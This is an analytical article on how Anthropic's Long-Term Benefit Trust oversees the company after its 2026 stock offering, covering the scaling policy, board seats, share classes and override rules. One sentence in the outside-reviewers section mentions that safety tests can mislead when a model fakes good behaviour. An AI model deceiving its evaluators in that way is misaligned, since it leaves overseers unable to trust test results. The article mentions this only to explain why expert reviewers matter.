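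But both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose risks anyway. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a broader condition, which is met if the decision rests even partly on marginal risk. It is unclear whether Anthropic later narrowed the rule or GovAI was simplifying it.

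It makes sense to require the consent of people with no stake in the release, because a company could use marginal risk to justify almost anything while a rival is close behind. Earlier versions of the policy lacked this exception because Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did.

However, the trust approves reports rather than releases. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, and each report covers models that are already on the market, so a model could reach customers before the trustees had a report on it to approve. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require the trust to approve that analysis.

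The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, so the two executives who approve the report presumably make that judgment, at least at first. The policy also doesn't explain what would happen to a model already on sale if the trustees refused approval.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic gave the trust two further powers in version 3.2 of the policy, on 29 April 2026. The trustees can require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic only consults the board about the reviewers, so the trust has more power over that choice than the directors it elects.

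The reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model fakes good behaviour. Their organisation, the people doing the review and those people's superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. When Anthropic publicly describes the trustees, it mentions only the financial restriction. The reviewers see almost everything in the report, since Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

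Being able to choose an expert reviewer could do a lot to make up for the trustees' lack of technical expertise, because they would not have to find the flaw in a biological weapons test themselves. They would still have to recognise when a report needed a second opinion. The review could also be private, so outsiders might never learn that the trustees had asked for one.

The trustees might have to vote on a report before its review is finished. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished first in future. The policy sets no deadline for the trustees' approval, so they could insist on waiting, but Anthropic would probably press them to hurry if it were losing customers to a rival.

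### From the first policy to the current one

Under the first version of the policy, in September 2023, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, and Anthropic had to share its safety test results promptly with both the board and the trust. The trustees had no approval power and no right to call in outside reviewers.

One of the trustees, Paul Christiano, did understand the tests. His testing team, ARC Evals, had helped to develop the policy. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post, quotes the announcement in which Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for this help, particularly on testing whether models could act autonomously. Christiano could therefore have judged for himself whether Anthropic was following the policy. By July 2026 the trust had much more formal power, but no trustee with that kind of experience.

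Under version 2 of the policy, the trustees received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic went ahead with its release. Version 3.4 guarantees them only prompt notice after the executives have approved a Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to brief them "regularly" on model training, test results and safeguards. These briefings may give them the same information just as early, but "regularly" could mean every week or twice a year.

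The board can still change the policy after consulting the trust, and it could remove the trustees' right of approval the same way. Directors chosen by the trustees would be unlikely to do this against the trustees' wishes, but the trust can rely on them only when they are a majority.

### Advice, meetings and staff

Outside the scaling policy, the trustees' advisory role is loosely defined. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trustees' advice covers "critical decisions", but it didn't list these decisions or promise to seek the advice before making them.

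Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust's documents require the trustees to consult the company on certain key matters and to consider the views of the directors and the chief executive when choosing new trustees. Anthropic's 2025 statement that trustees are selected in consultation with the company therefore did not reflect a change in the rules.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. This right is broad, and "resources" could cover an assistant, a lawyer or time with a model. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose cost clearly outweighs its benefit. The confidentiality exception could matter a great deal if the trustees wanted to know how an intelligence agency was using Claude. Morley and colleagues do not explain who would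 settle a dispute over a refusal.

The trustees have said very little in public about their work, so it is hard to tell how much they use this right. Stubbs told Kahn in a statement that he uses AI tools in his research every day, but any paying customer can do that. Bernanke promised to contribute "in any way I can". Fontaine mentioned the trust's "team", by which he may have meant staff or just the other trustees. The statements released with their appointments don't cover whether they can try a model before its release, whether anyone works for them full time, or how often they meet, so outsiders can't tell whether being a trustee takes a few days a year or a day every week.

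Serving as a trustee is unlikely to be anyone's main job. Shah, Fontaine and Stubbs all have jobs elsewhere, and Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. He will also spend some of the time he has for Anthropic helping with its economic research.

### Whether the trust has a veto

The Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German described an opaque trust that could fill the board and block important decisions. The prospectus, however, explicitly denies the trust and its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

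The two descriptions are compatible if "block" includes getting a majority of directors to vote against something. That is a much weaker power than "block" suggests, because the trustees would first have to fill their seats and then persuade the people in them. Their right to refuse to approve a Risk Report fits the Journal's description better. It is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, since whether to release a dangerous model because competitors will do so anyway is surely a question of strategy. The most likely explanation is that the prospectus describes the trust's formal legal authority, while the right of approval comes from what Anthropic calls a voluntary framework.

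| Type of right | What it covers | Can the trustees use it to stop Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Some major actions under the charter; Risk Reports after executives approve them | No, but they can alert or replace directors |
| Consultation | Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy; general advice on critical decisions | No |
| Request | Information and resources; outside review of a Risk Report | No |
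| Approval | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; the choice of outside reviewers | Yes, while the policy stays in force |
| Veto | Conversion of the trust's own Class T share into ordinary stock | Only to protect the trust's share; no general veto over company decisions is publicly known |

The Journal's wording therefore overstates the trustees' everyday power, but the prospectus understates their role in decisions about catastrophic risk. Anthropic would be embarrassed to ignore a refusal from the trustees or rewrite the policy to get around it. That might give them more influence than the policy's legal status suggests, as long as they were willing to make the refusal public.

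### Relying on the company for information

The trustees learn most of what they know about Anthropic's models from Anthropic. Its staff design the tests, run many of them, decide which results matter and write the report. This can cause trouble even if everyone is honest. A team that has spent six months on a model will tend to believe its own reassuring explanation for an odd result, and a trustee who reads the report over a weekend may have no reason to doubt it.

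Outside directors of large companies have a similar problem, and American law helps some of them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and employees must have a confidential way to send it their concerns about the accounts. Congress passed the law after executives at Enron and WorldCom hid serious problems from their boards.

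Anthropic's trustees can ask for resources, and since April 2026 they have been able to call in reviewers who don't depend on the company. Anthropic also shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if it left out something important. Mowshowitz understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept "embedded evaluators" too, though the trustees would benefit only if the evaluators could report to them.

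The most obvious omission is a way for employees to reach the trust. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously to a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board gets a quarterly summary and hears promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. The policy gives the trust no part in this process. An engineer who thought the executives were misleading the trustees could complain to those executives, to the board in some cases, or to the public, but would have no official way to tell the trustees.

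The trust also has no publicly known budget or technical staff of its own. One experienced researcher working full time for the trustees, with access to models before release, could read the raw test results and tell them which questions to ask. Anthropic could easily afford the salary, and the trustees may already have the right to request such a person as a resource. But the researcher would be much more useful if the trustees did the hiring and Anthropic could not fire that person.

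## The votes held by founders and employees

Until the public offering, Anthropic's founders ran the company without special voting stock. In November 2026 they gained a majority of the ordinary stockholder vote, and employees gained a say over one of the trust's four board seats. The trust kept its Class T share, but its board majority is now less secure than it looks from the number of seats alone.

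The founders owned only a small share of the company they controlled. Dario Amodei held about 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With one vote per share, outside investors could have replaced him and his sister on the board. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the new supervoting stock as a way to insulate the founders from investor pressure. Anthropic then asked its existing stockholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

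### Five classes of stock

The offering left Anthropic with five classes of common stock, and investors can buy only Class A on the exchange.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full | Public investors, the co-founders and other stockholders |
| E | Only on a few specified matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
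| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | The Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who fill four of seven seats | None | The trust |

The general vote covers matters put to stockholders as a whole, such as a merger, a stockholder's proposal or the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust's four seats are filled in a separate election in which only the Class T share counts. Popular AI warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

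The founders and the trust can block each other on some questions. Under Delaware law, a merger usually needs approval from both the board and the stockholders. A board led by Class T directors could refuse to propose a merger the founders wanted, and the founders could vote down one the board supported.

Class F also makes it hard to remove Dario Amodei from the board. The Class T directors could dismiss him as chief executive if they had the votes, but directors of a Delaware company can't remove one another. He could stay on as a director, and help oversee his successor, for as long as the Founder LLC supported him.

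### How the founders' share works

The seven members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how the Class F share votes. The Amodei siblings therefore need to persuade only two of the others.

Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding and co-leads its experimental products team, is not a member. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the prospectus that he is "often referred to as a co-founder" but will have no part in voting the share (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The prospectus's other references to co-founders also exclude him, so he presumably votes with the employees.

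The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price of $83 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Together, their shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the Class F share's 50.1%. A founder can also give away 98% of their shares and keep a say. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs, which would have reduced their influence without a rule like this.

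If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to keep a director, three want to replace her and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the replacement, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the replacement wins with 60% of the total, the same result as without the Class F share. The founders can still vote their own Class A shares, but the other holders could easily outvote them.

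While the Class F share exists, public investors can ordinarily decide a general vote only if there is a falling-out among seven people who have worked together for years. The investors can't bring this about themselves.

The founders' voting share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, as founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority. Five members need three votes and three members need two, so two people could eventually control 50.1% of the general vote. According to 凤凰网, the founders can also choose to give up their control ten years after the offering, but its account doesn't suggest that they must.

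Each founder can name successors in a confidential ranked list, so investors may not know who would inherit some control of the company. Lichtenberg's description of the cutoff counts only the original seven, which suggests that successors could not preserve the share by themselves. Even so, a successor could hold a deciding vote while three founders remained. Anthropic justifies the founders' power by their particular commitment to its mission, but that argument is weaker for a successor whose name is secret.

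### The board after the founders

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A stockholders will decide the general vote themselves, but they will still elect only three of the seven directors. The trust will elect the other four, which is why Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic after enough founders leave.

At that point the board also becomes staggered, with one of its three groups of directors up for election each year. Seven directors would be split into two groups of two and one of three. If the three directors chosen by general vote were in different groups, an investor who bought most of the Class A stock would need three annual elections to replace them all.

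KSL notes that companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies now elect every director annually so that stockholders can hold them to account. At Anthropic, a staggered board seems to add little protection while the trust exists, because a buyer who won all three seats would still face four Class T directors. It would add much more if the trust disappeared as well, because a buyer would then need at least two elections to win a majority, which would give the existing directors time to respond.

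The cost falls partly on the trust, whose own directors could also become harder to remove.

### The check on the trust's fourth seat

Anthropic is a controlled company, meaning that a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. It has used that status to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee.

This committee has two roles in the trust's affairs. One is to receive notice of new trustees, which the trustees must give before making an appointment, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Anthropic's president can therefore learn before the public does who is about to join the body that oversees her company, although the notice requirement doesn't give the committee the power to approve the appointment.

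The committee's other, more powerful role concerns one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. When the trustees choose someone for this seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the committee can withhold its approval and send the question to an employee vote. 凤凰网 described this rule in October, after the first public filing. Zinner's summary of the final prospectus mentions an "additional approval requirement" for one of the trust's four seats, so a version of the rule was still in place when the shares were sold.

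The trust can fill the other three seats without this check. But the founders also control three seats, so the designated seat gives the trust its majority. If the trustees and the founders disagreed, and every director sided with whoever had chosen them, the designated director would decide the outcome.

The committee can send the trust's choice to the employees, but published accounts of the rule describe no power to install its own candidate. The committee also can't dismiss a designated director whom the trustees want to keep. The rule makes it harder for the trust to replace a designated director, whichever side that director is on.

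There are good reasons for a check on the trustees. They are a small group that answers to no stockholders or voters and meets out of public view, and most of them know less about AI than the people they oversee. A few bad appointments could give control of the trust to people who would damage Anthropic or its mission. Employees would probably notice this before anyone else.

Employees already had an informal veto. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) observes that Anthropic's structure seems to make that power formal. A vote may be fairer than a public letter if the ballot is secret, because employees who privately agree with the board can vote that way.

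Anthropic created the trust because it thought people who profit from the company should not be the only ones overseeing it. Employees depend on the company for their jobs, and many own stock. In a dispute, they would also be asked to support or oppose the executives they work for. When Altman was fired, OpenAI's employees were about to get a chance to sell shares at a high price, and the crisis put that sale at risk. No one can know how many of them signed the letter calling for his return because of the sale, but the trust's designers tried to prevent similar doubts about the trustees' motives.

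Daniela Amodei's seat on this committee is particularly odd, because she can take part in deciding whether to contest the trust's choice of a director who would supervise her and her brother. She can sit on it only because the trust's own majority makes Anthropic a controlled company, which Nasdaq exempts from having an independent committee. Nasdaq doesn't require controlled companies to use the exemption, so Anthropic could have kept her off.

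### A contested removal

Suppose a full board has to decide whether to delay a new model for another two months of testing. Three Class T directors want the delay. The designated director reads the evidence, decides that the tests were adequate and votes with the Amodeis and the third director elected by general vote. The delay fails by four votes to three.

Three of the four trustees think this is the latest in a series of bad decisions and agree to remove the designated director. They can't claim misconduct, because directors are supposed to use their own judgment, so the removal is without cause and goes to the nominating committee.

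The committee could accept the removal, since Daniela Amodei is only one member and others might think the trustees should be free to choose their own directors. If it refuses, the trustees would have to win over Anthropic's employees, who would have heard the executives' arguments every week at company meetings. Most employees have probably never met a trustee. The trustees would need to explain why the model worried them, perhaps using test results that the company considers confidential.

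If the employees side with the committee, the designated director stays and the board remains four to three against the delay. The trustees are then worse off, because the director owes the seat partly to the people the trustees wanted restrained. The trustees could choose someone else when the term ends, but the committee could contest that choice too. Under Delaware's default rule, a director stays in office until a successor is elected, so the same person might remain during the dispute.

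If the employees side with the trustees, the seat becomes empty. The directors are then split three to three, and a motion to delay the release still fails. The trustees have to propose a successor, the committee can refuse again, and there could be a second employee vote. The trust would have four directors again only after winning that vote, and the new director would still have to study the evidence before deciding how to vote. By then the model would probably have been on sale for weeks.

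Winning an employee vote would still help the trustees a great deal. OpenAI's board could not enforce its decision to fire Altman because the employees sided with him. A chief executive whose staff had voted against him would find it very hard to ignore the trust. Anthropic has many employees who care about AI safety, and some of them might know more than the trustees about what was wrong with the tests. The rule can therefore help either the founders or the trustees, depending on whom the employees believe, though the executives have far more opportunities to persuade them.

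If the empty Class T seat is the designated one, the trustees' next appointment could be the first subject to this check. If it isn't, they can fill the seat and bring their appointees back to four without it.

### What outside investors can do

Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering covered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The buyers paid about $94 billion in total but can't elect a director unless the founders are divided. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that they generally could not affect any stockholder vote or board election, "regardless of how they vote".

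Wise calls it concerning that so few people hold this much power and objects, fairly, that public stockholders must take the founders' good intentions on faith. Investors who thought the company was spending recklessly or neglecting safety could not replace the directors responsible. They could sue in some circumstances or sell their shares, but selling gives them little control when the company has just raised more money than it needs for the next year of commitments.

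Public stockholders elsewhere increasingly accept similar terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks in the three years after listing, and those with a single class have returned 2.4 points less. These figures suggest that investors haven't usually lost money by giving up votes, but it may be that only founders of very promising companies can demand such terms. The figures also don't show whether founder control benefits anyone other than stockholders.

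Anthropic's earlier investors lost the board seat reserved for them. Yasmin Razavi had held it, and she was still listed as their choice in October 2026. After the offering, the general vote elects all three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A venture investor can still sit on the board, but now only with the founders' support.

Amazon and Google have the largest gap between ownership and votes. Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4% after the offering and a concurrent private stock sale, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, those stakes would together be worth about $420 billion. They own nearly three times as much of the company as the seven founders combined, but they hold it in Class N stock, which gives them no general votes. Neither company had voting shares in 2024, so the offering left their position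 unchanged.

Class N stock normally has no votes, but Delaware law generally lets its holders vote separately on a charter amendment that would damage the class's particular rights. If Amazon sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and the buyer can vote them. That wouldn't threaten the founders, because all Class A shares split the same 49.9% of the votes.

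Large partners have ways to apply pressure without votes. The private sale of non-voting stock raised $26 billion from Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of these companies already supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, directly or through partners, and denying them votes does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on them. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence Anthropic's decisions.

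### Protection from the market or from the trust

Anthropic explains this by describing its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Stockholders in a listed company may well lose patience with expensive safety work, especially when a rival is growing faster. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Without the Class F share, a hedge fund could have campaigned for three board seats and used them to press for faster releases.

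But the trust already protected the other four seats, so investors could not have won a majority of the board even if Anthropic had sold shares with ordinary votes. The Class F share adds control of the remaining seats and of general votes, including a strong position in any attempt to change the trust. This protection from the market is useful, but the founders control it, and they are among the individuals who benefit most from a high share price. Even after giving away 80% of their shares, each would have stock worth about $4 billion at the offering price. Anthropic itself argued in 2023 that people with a large financial stake needed an outside check.

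The founders may still protect the mission better than a hedge fund would. They could have earned more by keeping all their shares, and several of them worked on AI safety before it was profitable. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The founders' votes could also do either, depending on how they behave when the trust disagrees with them.

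The committee could only protect the designated director's seat from the trustees, since outside investors have no part in choosing Class T directors. Fear of the market therefore can't explain the rule about that seat. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is broadly right for the designated seat, as long as the committee goes along with the founders, but too strong for the other three, whose directors the trustees can appoint and remove without the committee's approval.

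OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee themselves. Anthropic keeps its trustees off the board and gives them no stock, which makes them more independent as individuals. But they control only three seats outright, and those three directors need a fourth vote to delay a model. If the designated director disagrees with them, the trustees can get that vote only with the consent of a committee that includes Anthropic's president, or of employees who work for her.

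## How the trust can be changed or overridden

Anthropic's nominating committee and employees can contest one of the trust's four board seats. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers, even if every trustee objects. Anthropic disclosed this "failsafe" when it announced the trust in 2023. How much it threatens the trust depends on how large the majority has to be, which shares count towards it and who owns them.

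### Three ways to change the terms

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make an amendment that materially alters the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it. This was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, which happened in November 2024.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees' consent.

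The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense because trustees who choose most of the directors could pick people willing to help them rewrite the trust's terms, and the stockholders would have no say.

Anthropic presented the supermajority rule as a way to correct mistakes in an untested design. Its lawyers, Morley and colleagues, called it a failsafe against "the actions of the Voting Trustees" that protects stockholders' interests. The lawyers' explanation fits the rule better. The trustees would presumably agree to fix an obvious flaw in the design, so stockholders need the failsafe only when the trustees object.

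There is still a good case for having an override, because the trustees choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If the trustees started giving board seats to their friends, somebody would need a way to stop them. Investors might also have refused to put billions into a company if they could never regain control of its board.

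Stockholders hold the failsafe, even though the trust exists partly to balance their financial interests against the public's. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of investors can terminate the arrangement. Fortune called this a "kill switch".

### How large a majority

In 2023, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large a majority was needed to change or override the trust. They said only that the required majority would grow as the company learned from experience and its technology became more powerful. The figures came out in mid-2024 in the charter that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained, which called the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold".

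Secondary accounts put the threshold for stockholders to change or override the trust at 75% in 2023 and 85% in 2025. An automated source check by Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, found that both numbers are real but incomplete. Stockholders could use either of two routes, one of which later depended partly on the founders' own shares.

| Period | General stockholder route | Alternative route |
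|---|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2024 | 75% | Existed, but its terms are unconfirmed |
| From November 2024 | 85% | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, plus at least one other condition |
| After the November 2026 offering | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The general threshold therefore rose when the trust gained its board majority, as Anthropic had promised. The alternative route would have needed broad agreement among the founders. If all seven held equal amounts of voting common stock, six would have had to agree, because five would have held only about 71%.

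### The argument that the trust might be powerless

In May 2024, before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman wrote that the public information was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. He didn't claim to have proved this. He objected to Anthropic using the trust as evidence of its good intentions while withholding the details people needed to judge it. He didn't argue that the trust should be as powerful as possible.

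Stein-Perlman's main concern was the size of the supermajority, since requiring 60% of the votes is very different from requiring 95%. The threshold became known from the charter within weeks, and he tentatively concluded that it was very reasonable.

He also suspected that a few profit-minded investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough stock to reach the threshold easily. Neither company owned voting shares, but it was harder to find out who did. Stein-Perlman tried to work this out from the funding rounds but gave up, because only some Series C shares carried votes and he couldn't tell which investors held them. An 85% threshold gives strong protection when hundreds of holders share the votes, but much less when a handful of like-minded funds own nearly all of them.

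Stein-Perlman also worried that the stockholders' right to "enforce" the trust agreement might give them a second way to disempower the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic later told him that this right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He welcomed the answer but had not verified it.

His most lasting argument was that stockholders might not need to use the failsafe, because trustees who know they can be overruled may avoid any decision that would provoke a vote. No charter can settle whether this happens, since trustees who held back for that reason would leave no public trace. But the threat works only if trustees believe stockholders have the votes to carry it out, and trustees can estimate that for themselves. They also have little to lose personally, since the role is part-time and carries no equity. The fear of achieving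 nothing probably deters them more than the fear of losing the position.

Stein-Perlman also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence that the trust agreement's terms were weak, because he could hardly imagine how else publishing it would hurt the company. He suggested letting an outside auditor read the agreement and report back. The charter weakened this inference, because the thresholds Anthropic had not disclosed turned out to be fairly strict. Companies also often keep contracts private out of habit or legal caution.

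One commenter on the post argued that most governance bodies are mediocre, especially in extreme cases, and that outsiders should assume so until they see strong evidence otherwise. The commenter added that they shouldn't accept weaker evidence just because strong evidence is hard to produce. This is a sensible standard for the trust. Good terms would show that it could work, but the trustees would still have to be willing to use them.

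### The lock on the Class T share

By October 2026, Anthropic's charter no longer appeared to let other stockholders override the trust. loops read the version adopted the month before and found no such provision. The charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary common stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

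Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the charter, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all used the same amendment process. Either Anthropic changed this later, or the trust agreement had always contained a separate override alongside the charter's protections.

Delaware law also normally requires a class of stock to approve any charter amendment that would take away its special rights, and the trust owns all of Class T. The board must propose the amendment first, and the trust elects most of the board when its seats are full.

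However, the protection these charter rules give the share depends on the trust agreement, which determines who controls it. If the agreement lets a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees, for example, the new trustees could consent to converting the share without anyone violating the charter. If stockholders could instead dissolve the trust, the agreement would presumably specify who received the share.

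Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. According to KSL, the company wrote in the prospectus that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the stock passed to someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

That would be a weak substitute for the trust. The new holder could replace four of the seven directors with people who gave the mission very little weight but still met the lenient legal test for balancing it against profit. The company could also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a two-thirds stockholder vote for this, but since 2020 a majority has generally been enough, unless the company's charter requires more.

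Unless someone overrides the trust, it can keep its Class T share indefinitely. Lichtenberg notes that this share, unlike the founders' Class F share, has no expiration date.

### What Anthropic published before the offering

Outsiders could read the charter years before the trust agreement because companies have to file their charters with the state. The trust agreement was a private contract that the trust didn't have to disclose in public filings.

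Anthropic filed the trust agreement on 26 October as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, more than three years after announcing the trust and 29 months after Stein-Perlman's post. Securities law probably influenced the timing more than the critics did. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its important contracts, and loops had guessed that the offering might make the agreement public.

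It is unclear whether the voting agreement is still in force. loops inferred that it was in force in September because that month's charter used its definition of "Founders" and said that the trust's signing of it would not count as a transfer of the Class T share. PPC Land counts 33 exhibits in the filing, including an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but lists nothing called a voting agreement. The voting agreement may have ended with the offering, as such contracts between private investors commonly do, or Anthropic may have moved some of its terms into the stockholders' agreement.

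There is no public evidence that the trust promised in the voting agreement to elect only people whom the founders or investors accepted. Such a promise would have left it with less control over its four seats than the charter suggests.

Several points about the current failsafe remain unconfirmed, and Exhibit 99.1 is the main place to check them:

- the size of the supermajority now required
- whether the founders' Class F share and the partners' non-voting Class N stock count towards it
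- whether founders or employees must also approve a change separately
- who can call the vote, and how much warning the trustees get
- what happens to the Class T share if the trust ends
- how much stock someone must own, and for how long, to take the trustees to court.

### The arithmetic after the offering

If the old thresholds still apply and count every vote stockholders can cast on general matters, outside investors can't override the trust by themselves. Even if every Class A holder voted against the trust, they would have only 49.9% of those votes, far short of 75%.

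The founders can't override the trust with the Class F share alone either. That share gives them 50.1% of the vote, so they need another 24.9 percentage points to reach 75%, which is half of the Class A votes, and another 34.9 points to reach 85%, which is 70% of them.

But the founders also own Class A shares. They hold roughly a tenth of the company, and about a third of the company is Class N stock belonging to Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, so the founders have around 15% of the Class A votes. If they all voted together, they would have nearly 58% of the total vote. They would then need about 41% of everyone else's votes to reach 75%, or about 65% to reach 85%. PPC Land reports that Dario Amodei also has irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities, which would slightly reduce the number of votes the founders need from others.

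Low turnout could make overriding the trust much harder. If the threshold is a share of all existing votes, an uncast vote has the same effect as a vote for the trust, and many small investors never vote. If a quarter of the other holders' votes went uncast, the founders would need about 86% of the rest to reach the 85% threshold.

The founders would have the best chance of getting stockholders' support after the trust had cost investors money. If the share price fell because the trust's directors delayed a model, stockholders might be happy to help the founders override the trust. The failsafe therefore threatens the trust most when the trust is doing what its designers intended.

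The result changes a great deal if the agreement counts different shares. The estimates below use the same rough figures for ownership.

| Votes counted | Could other holders override the trust without the founders? | Support the founders would need from other holders |
|---|---|---|
| All general votes (Class A and Class F) | No | 41% for a 75% threshold, 65% for 85% |
| Class A only | At 75%, with almost nine-tenths of the other holders' votes; at 85%, only if practically all of them agreed | 71% for 75%, 82% for 85% |
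| All shares with economic rights (Class A and Class N) | At 75%, with 83% of the other holders' shares; at 85%, with 94% | 72% for 75%, 83% for 85% |

If Class N shares counted in the vote, Amazon and Google could protect the trust by voting together against a change. They own about 28% of the company, so nobody could reach even 75% without at least one of them. In 2024, though, Stein-Perlman feared that the same two companies might help to abolish the trust.

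The rule may require approval from several groups rather than set a single percentage. Stokel-Walker writes that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, as converting the Class T share does. Employees' Class E stock carries votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". If these include the trust's terms, a change might need separate approval from founders and employees. That would fit Mowshowitz's view that these two groups can together overrule the trust.

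Requiring employees' consent would protect the trust if Anthropic's staff valued it. But PPC Land notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. A safety researcher who left in protest and joined another lab could no longer vote on whether to keep the trust.

Any override would also take time. Under Delaware law, only the board can call a special stockholder meeting unless the charter or bylaws give someone else that right, and a board led by Class T directors would be reluctant to call one to abolish the trust. The trust agreement might let stockholders sign written consents instead, but in a listed company with thousands of holders, gathering enough votes could take weeks. Until then, the trustees could keep electing and removing directors. They could also publicly explain their actions, which might win over some stockholders whose votes the founders needed.

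The founders lose their advantage when the Class F share ends. If the 85% threshold then applied to Class A alone, investors could override the trust without any founder's help, but they would need almost everyone to vote and agree. Stockholders at large listed companies often leave more than 15% of votes uncast, so the trust might then be harder for stockholders to override than it is now.

### Who can take the trustees to court

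Enforcing the trust agreement, as distinct from changing it, means asking a court to make the trustees follow its existing terms. In 2023, according to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic could do this, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company's equity for long enough.

The holding period may exist to keep out activist investors. Without one, a fund that thought Anthropic's safety commitments were hurting its profits could buy a large stake and sue the trustees the next day. As of early December 2026, people who bought shares in the offering have owned them for only about two weeks, so they probably can't sue yet even if their stake is large enough.

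Morley and colleagues referred to a percentage of equity, which may not mean a percentage of votes. If Class N stock counts toward that percentage, Amazon and Google, which can't vote for directors, are among the few holders likely to qualify. They might then be able to sue the trustees, who elect most of the board.

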